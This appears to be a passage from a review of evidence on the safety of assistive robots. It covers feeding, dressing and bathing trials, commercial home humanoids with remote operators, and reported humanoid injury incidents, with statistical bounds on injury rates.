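| Washington | outlining food, detecting faces, part of one or more spearing motions | the straight path to the face, the stopping distance, withdrawal |
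| FEAST | recognising food and heads, interpreting requests, detecting personal gestures | the sequence of steps in each skill, the ranges of its settings |

The Washington robot had seven motions for spearing food. The paper describes them as based on motions learned from human data, but a footnote labels only one "human-informed". The other six are three baseline motions and variants of them. The robot could also learn which motion suited which food, but the researchers switched this off for the six campus meals to make the robot more reliable. It used one motion throughout each meal, except when one participant asked for a change.

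In FEAST, users gave demonstrations only of signals. The man with the spinal cord injury recorded examples of himself holding his mouth open and of other movements, and a language model wrote a small program to tell them apart. He used this gesture at a social meal, where talking could have triggered the standard open-mouth signal. A mistake in detecting the gesture can bring the fork at the wrong moment, but it does not change the fork's path.

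None of these three systems used a policy trained by behaviour cloning to bring food to a person's mouth, so their success rates don't show whether compounding errors would be a problem in feeding. The trials do show that people can eat with a robot whose movements near the face are simple and predictable. This is a good reason to keep those movements programmed unless a learned policy offers something that programmed movements cannot.

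### What a clean record can show

The three papers report successful bites, interventions and questionnaire scores, but their results include neither a count of injuries nor the forces measured at the mouth. Nanavati and colleagues' detailed log of the six campus meals describes no injuries, but it could have missed pain that people would have reported if asked afterwards. Four of the five participants, and the community researcher, agreed that they had felt confident of remaining safe. Their answers measure confidence rather than safety, and the stop button did not work during one of these meals.

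Suppose, generously, that all ten home meals with the Washington robot passed without injury. If the chance of injury at each meal is $p$ and the meals are independent, the chance of $n$ clean meals in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

With $n = 10$, the bound is 26%, so ten meals without an injury are compatible with a robot that injures its user at one meal in four. For the six FEAST meals, the bound would be 39%.

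Someone who eats three times a day eats 1,095 meals a year. To show that a robot injures each user less than once a year on average, a trial would need about 3,300 meals without an injury. That is three years of meals for one person, or a month of meals for about 37 people. A single injury would raise the requirement to about 5,200 meals. This is a modest target, because one injury per user per year would mean almost three injuries a day among 1,000 users.

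It is also generous to assume that the meals are independent. Ten meals with one man in one home involve the same body, the same furniture and much the same food, so they provide little evidence about how the robot would perform with someone else. A trial with 37 people would be better than one that followed a single person for three years, even with the same number of meals.

Changing the robot further reduces the number of meals that test any one version. Nanavati and colleagues updated their software twice during the campus study, so only two of the six people ate with the final version. Two meals without a failure give an upper bound of 78% on the failure rate. The team also changed the route planner before the home study. Each change was sensible, and small changes may not justify discarding all the earlier evidence, but keeping it requires an argument that it still applies. This problem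 would be worse for a policy that developers retrain every week.

The safety record also depended on both the robot and the researchers. Two people were ready to stop the arm when the first large movement occurred. If only injuries were counted, that meal would be recorded as safe, although it included a dangerous movement and a failed stop button. Reporting two large movements in six meals is much more informative than reporting no injuries. Trials this small should therefore report every unexpected movement, every contact with the face and every failed safeguard, along with who or what prevented harm.

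Being fed by a carer has its own risks, so a fair judgement of the robots should also compare the two. Nanavati and colleagues asked people to rate eating with carers and with the robot, and the robot scored well on control and independence. The trials did not compare how often carers and robots cause choking or injury.

### Relying on the person who is eating

Nanavati and colleagues' main conclusion is that users can overcome many problems if they have enough control, and their results support this. The person eating can feel a cough coming before any camera could detect it, can tell when the fork is aimed too high, and decides what counts as too close. The meals that the community researcher steered manually would have failed if the robot could only act on its own.

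User control has limits as a protection against injury, though, because many people operate the robot with the same parts of the body they use to eat. The participant who used voice control could not give commands while chewing. The community researcher worked his phone with a joystick in his mouth and clicked by sucking on a straw, which could make him choke if he had food in his mouth. To send the robot away after a bite, he had to move his head around the fork to reach the joystick. In the FEAST study, the man with the spinal cord injury could not see the screen when the fork or cloth was at his mouth, so he could not check what the robot was waiting for. A separate stop button helps with all of these problems if the person can press it in time.

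Reacting in time also requires attention. The community researcher could eat while watching television but gave up working during meals because he had to keep watching the robot. People also give commands by accident. An accidental stop caused the PR2's only failure in the laboratory. In Washington, one participant hit the emergency stop by mistake, and another's phone registered a number he mentioned in conversation as a command.

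The people in these trials were relatively well equipped to protect themselves. All eight laboratory participants in the PR2 study were comfortable with a touchscreen, and the researchers recruited people who had no difficulty eating the chosen food. Henry Evans has trouble chewing and swallowing, so the team sat him upright and gave him only yogurt. They suggest that future robots may need an alarm to call a carer for users who cannot clear food from their own airway. Such an alarm works only if a carer is close enough to help within moments.

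Someone with advanced dementia may not understand the stop button, and someone in a spasm may be unable to press it. The force threshold, soft arm and breakaway fork have to prevent injury to these users without their help. The trials with attentive users cannot show how well those parts would work alone. Researchers could test this on a manikin with force sensors in its lips and palate by jerking its head forward as the fork arrives, without pressing the stop button.

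## Trials of robots that dress, bathe and move people

A feeding robot touches its user briefly at each mouthful, but a robot that pulls a sleeve up someone's arm stays in contact for most of a minute, and washing takes longer. The sleeve covers the arm as it goes on, hiding the elbow from the camera just when the robot has to turn there. Skin and joints vary far more among people who need this help than among the volunteers who usually stand in for them. A robot that lifts a limb or helps someone out of bed also has to carry part of their weight, which makes it harder to distinguish a necessary force from a harmful one.

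### Pulling on a sleeve

In *One Policy to Dress Them All*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested a learned policy on 17 people aged 19 to 29. The robot started with the garment already in its gripper and pulled one sleeve from the hand to the shoulder. It had a depth camera but no force sensor.

The researchers divided arm poses into 27 groups and trained a separate policy for each by trial and error in simulation, without learning from carers. They then trained a single policy partly by having it imitate those 27, which worked much better than training one policy on all the poses at once.

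An attempt counted as a success if the garment covered a marker near the top of the upper arm. The final policy succeeded in all 50 attempts on a manikin and in 57% of 425 attempts with people. On average, the sleeve covered 86% of a person's arm, but when it stopped short, someone would still have to pull it up the rest of the way. The manikin held one easy pose and the people held five poses, but the policy did worse with people even in the easy pose. The researchers suggest that some people's arms were unlike those in the simulation and that people moved slightly without meaning to.

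The five garments were a vest, a hospital gown and three cardigans. Real cloth stretched less and gripped more than simulated cloth, so sleeves sometimes caught on the arm. The robot scanned the arm only once, before it started dressing the person. In an extra test with one person, it coped when the elbow bent inwards by 5 degrees after the scan but failed at 10 degrees.

### Limiting the pull

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, added a model that predicts force. At each step, the robot samples a set of possible movements and looks for

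$$\arg\max_a\ \pi(a \mid o) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat f(o, F, a) \le 5.4 \text{ newtons}.$$

Here $\pi(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the dressing policy gives to movement $a$ when the camera shows $o$, and $\hat f$ is the predicted force, based partly on the last five force readings $F$. The robot discards any movement with a predicted force above the threshold and makes the most probable remaining one. This works like a safety filter, but it uses a trained network instead of the equations of motion, so its safety is not proven.

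Simulators do not model the force of cloth on a body accurately enough, so the researchers trained the force model on 264 dressing attempts with 11 people. They then tested the robot on 10 other people, aged 19 to 36, with a hospital gown and a long-sleeved cardigan. The robot covered 81% of the arm when it used the force model and 71% in each of two versions without it. Limiting the force probably improved the dressing because a strong pull often meant that the sleeve had caught.

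The force exceeded the threshold by an average of 0.089 newtons across all steps with the model, and by 0.34 and 0.39 newtons in the two versions without it. A low average can still include a sharp tug, since one reading of 9.9 newtons in an attempt of 50 steps would produce 0.089 if every other reading was below the threshold. A separate rule ended the attempt at 15 newtons. In about 4% of steps, every sampled movement had a predicted force above the threshold, and the robot made the one with the lowest predicted force instead of stopping.

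The researchers based the 5.4-newton threshold on forces in successful attempts and expected it to be comfortable. Those forces are weak evidence that it would be comfortable for someone with a sore shoulder. The sensor was at the robot's wrist, so it could not distinguish cloth pulling evenly around the forearm from cloth caught on a thumb.

Yiannis Demiris's group at Imperial College London had earlier adapted the robot's path to the individual. The group used cameras to model a person's range of motion and then planned how to put a vest on that person, according to *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2019). Sun and colleagues report that some of the group's systems also used force readings to reduce pulling. A separate project, I-Dress, used learning from demonstration for putting on a jacket sleeve and a shoe.

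### Arms that move

Both studies with trained policies asked people to keep their arms still. But in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people aged 21 to 39 to move while the robot dressed them, for example by scratching their head or using a phone. The researchers had retrained the policy on 192 attempts with eight other people, adding force readings as an input.

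Over 168 attempts with two long-sleeved garments, the robot covered 85% of the arm on average. When people lowered their arm, coverage fell to 60%. The sleeve then hid most of the arm from the camera, and some people pulled hard against the robot. An attempt ended if the force exceeded 18 newtons.

In simulations with moving arms, the earlier force model barely helped. The robot covered 37% of the upper arm with it and 36% without it, compared with 64% for the retrained policy. The force model can predict the effect of the robot's next movement, but not how the person will move. Retraining by behaviour cloning on the same recordings gave only 45% coverage, probably because many of the recorded attempts were poor and behaviour cloning copies those too.

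The retraining method instead rewarded progress and penalized force, with a force term of

$$r_{\text{force}} = -\min\left(1,\ \frac{F}{8}\right)^2,$$

where $F$ is in newtons. The researchers chose 8 because 95% of the recorded forces were below it. But the penalty stops growing there, so a 16-newton tug costs the same as an 8-newton one. Only the 18-newton stop limits how hard the robot can pull beyond that.

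The arm movements were meant to test how the robot would cope with tremor, spasticity or a change of posture. But people copied six of the seven movements from a video, and each robot step took about a second. A real spasm could jerk the arm against the sleeve before the robot's policy could respond. Until the policy reacted, the person's safety would depend on how easily the robot's arm gave way.

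### Washing a forearm

In *RABBIT*, Madan, Valdez and colleagues (2024) built a robot that washes, rinses and dries the forearm of someone lying in bed. Wet and dry skin look similar to an ordinary camera, so the robot also uses a thermal camera, which detects the cooler water. Software classifies the skin as dry, soapy or wet, and the robot plans strokes over the area that needs treatment.

The researchers programmed the strokes from care guidelines and had occupational therapists check them. The robot washes and rinses with long, firm strokes but pats the skin dry, because rubbing can irritate skin that blisters or tears easily. Its sponge sits on springs, which soften the contact when the force readings are wrong.

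Eleven people without mobility limitations tried the robot, along with a 45-year-old who had lived with multiple sclerosis for 26 years. The researchers had participants practise going limp by lifting their wrists and letting their arms drop onto the bed. They adjusted the force if someone found it uncomfortable. Participants rated the full wash 4.8 out of 5 for comfort and 4.3 for performance. These ratings are encouraging, but they do not measure the force or drag on the skin.

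The participant with multiple sclerosis kept their forearm turned palm-down, a position the researchers had not prepared for, but the robot still completed all three tasks. Their main discomfort came from soap and water left under the arm. Leftover soap can irritate skin, so a bathing robot can also do harm by touching too little, and a limit on maximum force does not prevent this.

The robot plans each stroke from a single picture, and the researchers say it would need to adjust its movements during a stroke to handle tremor. The thermal camera may also work less well with warm water, because the training images used water at about 20 °C, and water close to skin temperature would be much harder to distinguish from dry skin.

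### Copying a clinician's strokes

Lakshmipathy and colleagues, whose pressure-sensing gloves appeared earlier, wanted the robot to reproduce what clinicians do. Their dataset contains 128 recordings of body shape, hand motion, contact areas and pressure. To transfer a recording to the robot, their software finds the same contact points on a computer model of the manikin and calculates how the robot arm must move to reach them. The robot then washed the manikin's back at a twentieth of the clinician's speed.

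When the robot used feedback from its own glove, it adjusted its touch to match the clinician's total pressure without accounting for how that pressure was spread. Sixty pads at 0.1 newtons each and two pads at 3 newtons each both total 6 newtons, although the first might be a flat palm and the second a knuckle.

The feedback also caused a new problem. Friction sometimes curled the robot's fingers, and the hand could no longer reach the target pressure. The controller then pushed the arm further into the manikin, so the researchers added a time limit. Without feedback, the hand kept moving along its path and the soft fingers straightened by themselves.

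The researchers say the system is not ready for people. The manikin stayed still, but even the able-bodied volunteers in the recordings moved a lot, both by choice and because the clinicians were pushing them. No existing method tracks a moving body's shape quickly enough for this controller.

### What recordings of carers leave out

A hand can follow almost the same path over someone's skin whether it strokes lightly or presses firmly. In Lakshmipathy and colleagues' first reconstructions, the median gap between the glove's pads and the skin they were touching was 17 millimetres. Correcting the hand's position with the contact data reduced this to 5 millimetres. If soft tissue yields by a millimetre per newton, a 5-millimetre error in depth corresponds to 5 newtons, nearly as much as the force threshold in Sun and colleagues' dressing study.

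Pressure gloves help, but they have their own limitations. Many readings from gentle washing were too weak to distinguish from noise. Some stronger readings came from the clinician's thumb gripping the wipe, which put no pressure on the person. When clinicians used both hands, most of the high pressures came from the hand holding the person steady, so a robot that copied only the wiping hand would leave out that support.

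The recordings also leave out why the carer changed what they were doing. A carer raising someone's arm may stop because the shoulder stiffens, or because the person holds their breath or says it hurts. Suppose half the recordings show the carer continuing at 4 centimetres a second and the other half show them stopping because of stiffness. If the images look the same, a policy trained to minimize squared error will keep raising the arm at 2 centimetres a second in both cases, so it will push a stiff shoulder past the point where the carer stopped.

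Datasets of professional carers cover only some of these cues. OpenRoboCare, the dataset of 21 occupational therapists working on manikins, includes video with depth, body pose, eye gaze, touch and labels for each action, according to *RFM-HRI* (2026). Eye gaze can suggest what a therapist was checking, but a manikin shows no pain or fear for the therapist to respond to.

The SONAR dataset, described in *CRAB-H* (2026), comes closer to everyday work, with 61.7 hours of recordings from 14 professional carers doing 23 nursing-home activities. But only the carers wore motion sensors, which recorded how they moved, not how hard they pressed or how the residents reacted. Moorman and colleagues plan to record video, robot movements and what care providers say while they teach a robot in a test home. They do not list force among the planned data, though the audio might include some of the providers'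 reasons for making a change.

### Whose bodies the robots touched

The table counts the people in the robot tests and leaves out those who only supplied training data.

| Study | Robot's task | Reported care recipients | Other participants | Stand-in for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | sleeve, arm still | 0 | 17 | manikin |
| Sun and colleagues | sleeve, arm still | 0 | 10 | none |
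| Hao and colleagues | sleeve, arm moving | 0 | 12 | none |
| Madan and colleagues | washing a forearm | 1 | 11 | none |
| Lakshmipathy and colleagues | washing a back | 0 | 0 | manikin |

If nobody took part twice, these trials involved 51 people, and the papers describe only one of them as having a severe mobility limitation. The feeding trials included more than a dozen people with motor impairments. The ten washing trials with the person who has multiple sclerosis and the ten home meals with the Washington robot are equally weak evidence about injuries.

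The volunteers' results may not apply to someone with a contracture, a lasting shortening of muscle or other tissue that keeps a joint from straightening. Wang and colleagues varied each of three joint angles by only 40 to 50 degrees in training. If an elbow is fixed in an unusual position, the robot may need to follow a path the policy has never tried, and the person cannot straighten the arm to help.

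The effects of pain and thin skin are also hard to study with these volunteers. They could feel a sleeve digging in and ask the researchers to stop, and a tug that doesn't harm them may tear the skin of someone who has taken steroids for years. None of the studies measured how drag was distributed over the skin, which matters for both sleeves and washcloths.

Holding an arm out for 30 attempts left most of Wang and colleagues' young participants with sore arms. Many people who need help with dressing cannot raise an arm at all, so a carer or another robot would have to hold it up.

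### Lifting an arm without a patient

The arm of a 70-kilogram adult weighs roughly 35 newtons. A robot that lifts it by the wrist while the shoulder rests on the bed carries about half that weight. This is close to the 15- and 18-newton limits at which the robots in the dressing studies stopped, so the same limits could halt the lift before the robot met any stiffness in the arm. Raising the limit by the weight of the arm would help only if the robot could estimate how much the person was lifting.

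Carers can feel resistance increase as a joint nears its limit. A robot that learned to recognise this by trial and error would have to approach the limit many times, and overshooting could tear tissue or dislocate a shoulder. An early prototype offers participants little benefit, so the risk is hard to justify. People with muscular dystrophy or spinal muscular atrophy can have joint ranges far below average, so tests on healthy shoulders do not show how far a robot can safely move theirs.

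Peiros, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Twins*, built a mechanical stand-in for such tests. Their "physical twin" is a motorised shoulder that reproduces the movements of the ball-and-socket joint and the shoulder blade. Researchers program the directions in which the arm may move freely. Outside that range, the motors push back with a torque of

$$\tau = k\,\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is how far the arm has gone past its limit and $k$ is the chosen stiffness. A robot can push too far without hurting anyone, and researchers can repeat the test with a different set of limits.

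A robot arm moved the twin in several directions and measured stronger resistance when the programmed range was smaller. It also lifted the twin by the upper arm, as in dressing, and from under the armpit, as in helping someone out of bed. These tests show that the twin can produce programmed limits, but not whether a robot could learn to stay within them.

The resistance was also very light. At the highest stiffness in the accuracy tests, 1.5 newton metres per radian, an arm 10 degrees past its limit pushes back with 0.26 newton metres, or about half a newton at the end of a 57-centimetre arm. A robot set to stop at 18 newtons would push the arm far past its limit without stopping. The measured torques were off by 0.02 to 0.09 newton metres, a substantial error when the intended torque is only 0.26.

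The accuracy tests used simple cones of 10, 20 and 30 degrees instead of limits measured on patients. The formula also ignores speed, although a spastic muscle resists more when someone stretches it quickly. Researchers could add a speed term and program limits that therapists have measured on individual patients. The device would still be a shoulder without skin or the rest of a body, so it could not show whether a robot's grip bruises someone or whether the person slides as the robot lifts.

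## Reports from robots working in homes

The robots that companies now offer for homes do almost none of the feeding, dressing and bathing described above. They vacuum, fold laundry, fetch drinks and remind people to eat. Most public information about them comes from manufacturers and short press visits.

### A reminder robot, a cleaner and a humanoid for sale

Brian Marquis, who has dementia and a traumatic brain injury, lives with his wife Brenda in New Hampshire. *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes*, an Associated Press story published in the Los Angeles Times (2026), describes their life with a wheeled robot they call Robbie. Several times a day, it rolls into the living room and prompts Brian to exercise, eat or drink. Momotaz Begum's laboratory at the University of New Hampshire is trying out the robot, a Stretch 4 made by Hello Robot, with the couple. Robbie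 follows a programmed care plan, which also hangs on their wall, and gives washing prompts only after Brian enters the bathroom. A Stretch 4 usually has a gripper that can hold a bottle while someone drinks through a straw, but the story doesn't describe Robbie doing this for Brian.

Brenda now goes shopping while Brian stays with the robot. The greatest risk then is probably that Brian falls or ignores a medicine reminder while nobody is there to help. Limits on the robot's force or speed wouldn't prevent either, and the story doesn't explain what the robot does in those cases.

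Tau Robotics rents out humanoid cleaning robots in San Francisco for $30 an hour, in a pilot open to 1,000 households. Its chief executive, Alexander Koch, said the company trains the robots first to imitate people and then to outperform them, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. So far, the robot can't climb stairs, and people mostly direct it where to vacuum.

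1X's Neo is a soft-bodied humanoid that is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and costs $20,000 or $499 a month. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article, reports that the first owners' robots will be able to do only basic tasks alone and will be blocked from cooking. For other tasks, owners can book a session in which a 1X employee steers the robot remotely, and Neo's policy learns from these sessions. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* gives opening a door as an example of what Neo can do alone and suggests that tasks longer than 30 seconds are probably too much for it.

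Neo completed no tasks without a human operator when the Wall Street Journal spent a day with it at 1X's headquarters in October 2025, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. By July 2026, reports also covered Neo's hands, which can sense touch and control force, but *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) still found that reliable autonomy was missing. These accounts draw on 1X's statements and journalists' tests, not customers' experience.

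| | Robbie (Stretch 4) | Tau's cleaner | Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does alone | programmed reminders and exercise videos | some cleaning | basic tasks |
| Remote operator | none described | technician supervises and can take over | 1X employee or the owner, in booked sessions |
| How someone stops it | not described | technician makes it lie down | not described |
| Closeness to people | same room; this model can hold out a drink | technicians try to keep people away from it | takes a mug from someone in company videos |

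SlashGear reports that Neo's synthetic tendons limit the force it can accidentally exert, but the tendons alone don't guarantee a gentle touch. Neo can lift 70 kilograms, which takes nearly 700 newtons. Even if two arms share the load, each exerts about five times the factory specification's 65-newton limit for pressing on the jaw muscle. The robot's software therefore has to limit force as well.

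### The technician in the headset

Tau's technicians wear virtual-reality goggles that show the view from the robot's two cameras. They steer the robot when it gets stuck and try to keep it away from people. If something goes wrong, they can switch it to a safety mode, in which it lies down on the floor.

This should work for problems that develop slowly and in view, such as a child wandering towards the robot, but it will be less effective against sudden ones. Suppose the video reaches the technician 0.2 seconds late, the technician takes 0.7 seconds to react, and the command takes 0.1 seconds to return. In that second, a robot hand moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 50 centimetres. A fall can be just as quick, since a rigid pole of Neo's height that has already tipped by 10 degrees reaches the floor in about a second.

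Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that humanoids are heavier than they look, may thrash as they try to get up after a fall, and can pinch someone who tries to pick them up. He said he would not want one near a child or a baby.

Lying down is a sensible way to stop in an empty kitchen, but the robot needs working motors and a clear patch of floor to do it. It could injure someone if the robot is leaning over their bed. The technician also needs a connection to send the command. SlashGear mentions a Tesla robot that collapsed on camera in December after its operator apparently disconnected. A home robot therefore needs a stop that someone in the room can use, and it needs to respond safely to a lost connection without the operator's help. The CBS report doesn't mention either feature for Tau's robot.

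Neo's remote employees provide less protection, because no 1X employee is watching when the robot's learned policy is working alone. They can connect only after the owner has booked a session and let them in by voice or phone, which stops them from looking around the house whenever they like. Rings of light on the robot's head change colour while they are connected.

Supervision is expensive. At $30 an hour, Tau's robot has to work almost 1,700 hours to earn back the $50,000 it cost to make, not counting technicians' pay. Koch hopes to reach 1,000 cleanings a week by 2027. If each took two hours and needed its own technician, Tau would need about 50 people working full time to watch robots. The company could save money by having each technician watch several robots, but the technicians would then react more slowly to each one.

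Households lose privacy when they use these robots. Tau trains on video from its robots, and Goldberg warned that this could include receipts and bills. Koch replied that Tau has full control over the data it collects. 1X promises to blur people in the operator's view and lets owners mark rooms that Neo may not enter. For a care robot, both protections would conflict with safety, because blurring a person's face would hide a grimace and a robot kept out of the bathroom couldn't help anyone there. People are likely to object most to a stranger watching them undress or wash, which is when having an operator watch would be most useful.

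Koch expects to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029, once the robots are more self-sufficient. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, also wants Neo to become fully autonomous, using data from early customers' homes. But a robot could finish every cleaning without help and still knock someone over once a month, so a record of how often technicians had to prevent harmful contact would be a much better basis for removing them than self-sufficiency. CBS News gives no such figures, and quotes Koch as saying that Tau is "not entirely sure ourselves where the limits are".

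### Kicks, falls and a failed remote link

The most serious injury in these reports happened in a science museum. On 12 November 2025, a five-year-old girl in Xiangyang, China, was standing near a humanoid robot when it took two steps forward, raised its leg and spun, kicking her in the mouth. She lost four teeth, two of them during later treatment. Ziniu News (紫牛新闻) interviewed her mother and the museum for *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026). A museum official said that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. The mother said that there was no barrier, and that nobody had given the family the operator's training records or the robot's logs. The company that ran the robot show confirmed to China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) that Unitree had made the robot (*5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人*, 2026).

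A similar kick in Urumqi on 1 June 2026 got more attention abroad because someone filmed it. A Unitree G1 performing martial arts at an amusement park struck a boy of about six in the stomach. 林's *新疆男童遭機械人踢中捂腹蹲地* reports that a parent told the newspaper Dahe Daily that the park's manager had been controlling the robot. 星岛头条's *机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童* (2026) reports that the parent called the police and said the boy was all right, and that the park did not answer Dahe Daily's questions. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) presented the kick as raising questions about harm by autonomous robots, but that framing is doubtful if the manager was controlling the robot, as the parent said.

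At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid toppled onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs while engineers tried to hold it down. Its remote-control connection had failed, according to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026), which relies on a social media post and quotes neither the manufacturer nor the organisers. *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026), from Russia's state news agency РИА Новости, traces the scene to a video report by the Chinese portal Cnwest. The video confirms the thrashing but not its cause. A lost connection alone doesn't explain the movements, which could have come from software trying to make the robot stand up or from a hardware fault.

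The table adds a collision in Chengdu that China Newsweek also describes.

| Incident | Reported harm | Reported cause | Who gave that explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiangyang, November 2025 | four teeth lost, three stitches | operator's mistake | the museum |
| Chengdu, February 2026 | older person knocked down, soft-tissue bruising | robot left its preset path, reason unknown | press report |
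| Urumqi, June 2026 | no serious injury | kick while the park's manager reportedly had control | a parent |
| Beijing, August 2026 | none reported | failed remote connection | social media post |

None of these incidents happened in a home, and none of the reports shows that a policy trained by imitation was at fault. Even when an operator chooses a kick, software has to move the joints and keep the robot balanced. That software may have been learned, but the reports don't describe it. They are better evidence about human control, since the museum blamed the person who was supposed to keep the robot at a safe distance. Technicians who remotely control robots in homes could make the same mistake.

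### Injuries without hours of use

Ziniu News reported the girl's November 2025 injury more than nine months later, in August 2026, while her family was still negotiating compensation. An injury in a private home, without a kindergarten group there to see it, could easily get no news coverage.

None of these reports cites an official injury database or a public reporting scheme for home robots. In the United States, people can report an injury from a household product to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which publishes complaints in a database. These complaints can reveal a dangerous fault, but they can't give an injury rate because they don't include the total hours worked by robots of that model.

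The number of robots is also changing too fast to tell from incident counts whether they are becoming more dangerous. China Newsweek cites an estimate that China's robot rental market was worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and would exceed 10 billion in 2026. If the number of performances also grew tenfold, there could be ten times as many accidents without each performance becoming riskier. Homes are a small part of the humanoid market. Barclays estimates that 15,000 humanoids were deployed in 2025, 90% of them in industrial settings, according to CBS News. That leaves about 1,500 for homes, shows and everything else.

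Tau could produce useful injury figures quite soon. If it reached 1,000 cleanings a week and recorded every injury, a year without one would put the 95% upper bound on the injury rate at about one in 17,000 cleanings. That would be far stronger evidence than the feeding trials can provide, but it would apply only to vacuuming and wiping counters, and only until Tau removed the technicians who watch the robots.

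### What disabled diners asked for

The six people in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, by Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026), would want more from a robot than a low injury rate. All of them have disabilities, from conditions such as quadriplegia, Parkinson's disease and multiple sclerosis, and need some help with eating or preparing food. They described an ideal restaurant meal with a robot, made pictures of it with a voice-controlled tool, and then answered interview questions. They never used a working robot, so the study shows what they expect to want, not how they would react to a real fork near their face.

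Kashyap and colleagues found that participants widely wanted a light or sound before the robot moved, so that it would not surprise them. The protections described earlier mostly limit how fast or hard a robot moves, and a robot could meet all of them and still startle someone who can't turn away. A warning signal would be cheap to add. Neo's coloured rings usefully show who is controlling the robot, but they don't show that its arm is about to move.

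They also wanted to switch between buttons, voice, eye gaze and head movements as their bodies tired. A single stop button would not meet that need. Voice control alone caused problems in VoicePilot, an earlier study that Kashyap and colleagues describe, in which 11 older adults gave spoken instructions to an Obi feeding robot. The system was slow to respond, and ambiguous commands made the robot do things the users had not intended.

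Participants expected carers to stay involved and correct the robot's mistakes. The researchers did not interview carers, restaurant staff or dining companions, so it is unclear whether those people would accept that job or know how to stop the robot.

Participants did not want the robot to infer their disabilities or reveal them to others at the table. A feeding robot can still respect personal limits by storing a setting such as "stop 3 centimetres outside the mouth" without storing a diagnosis, and the user can change that setting without explaining why.
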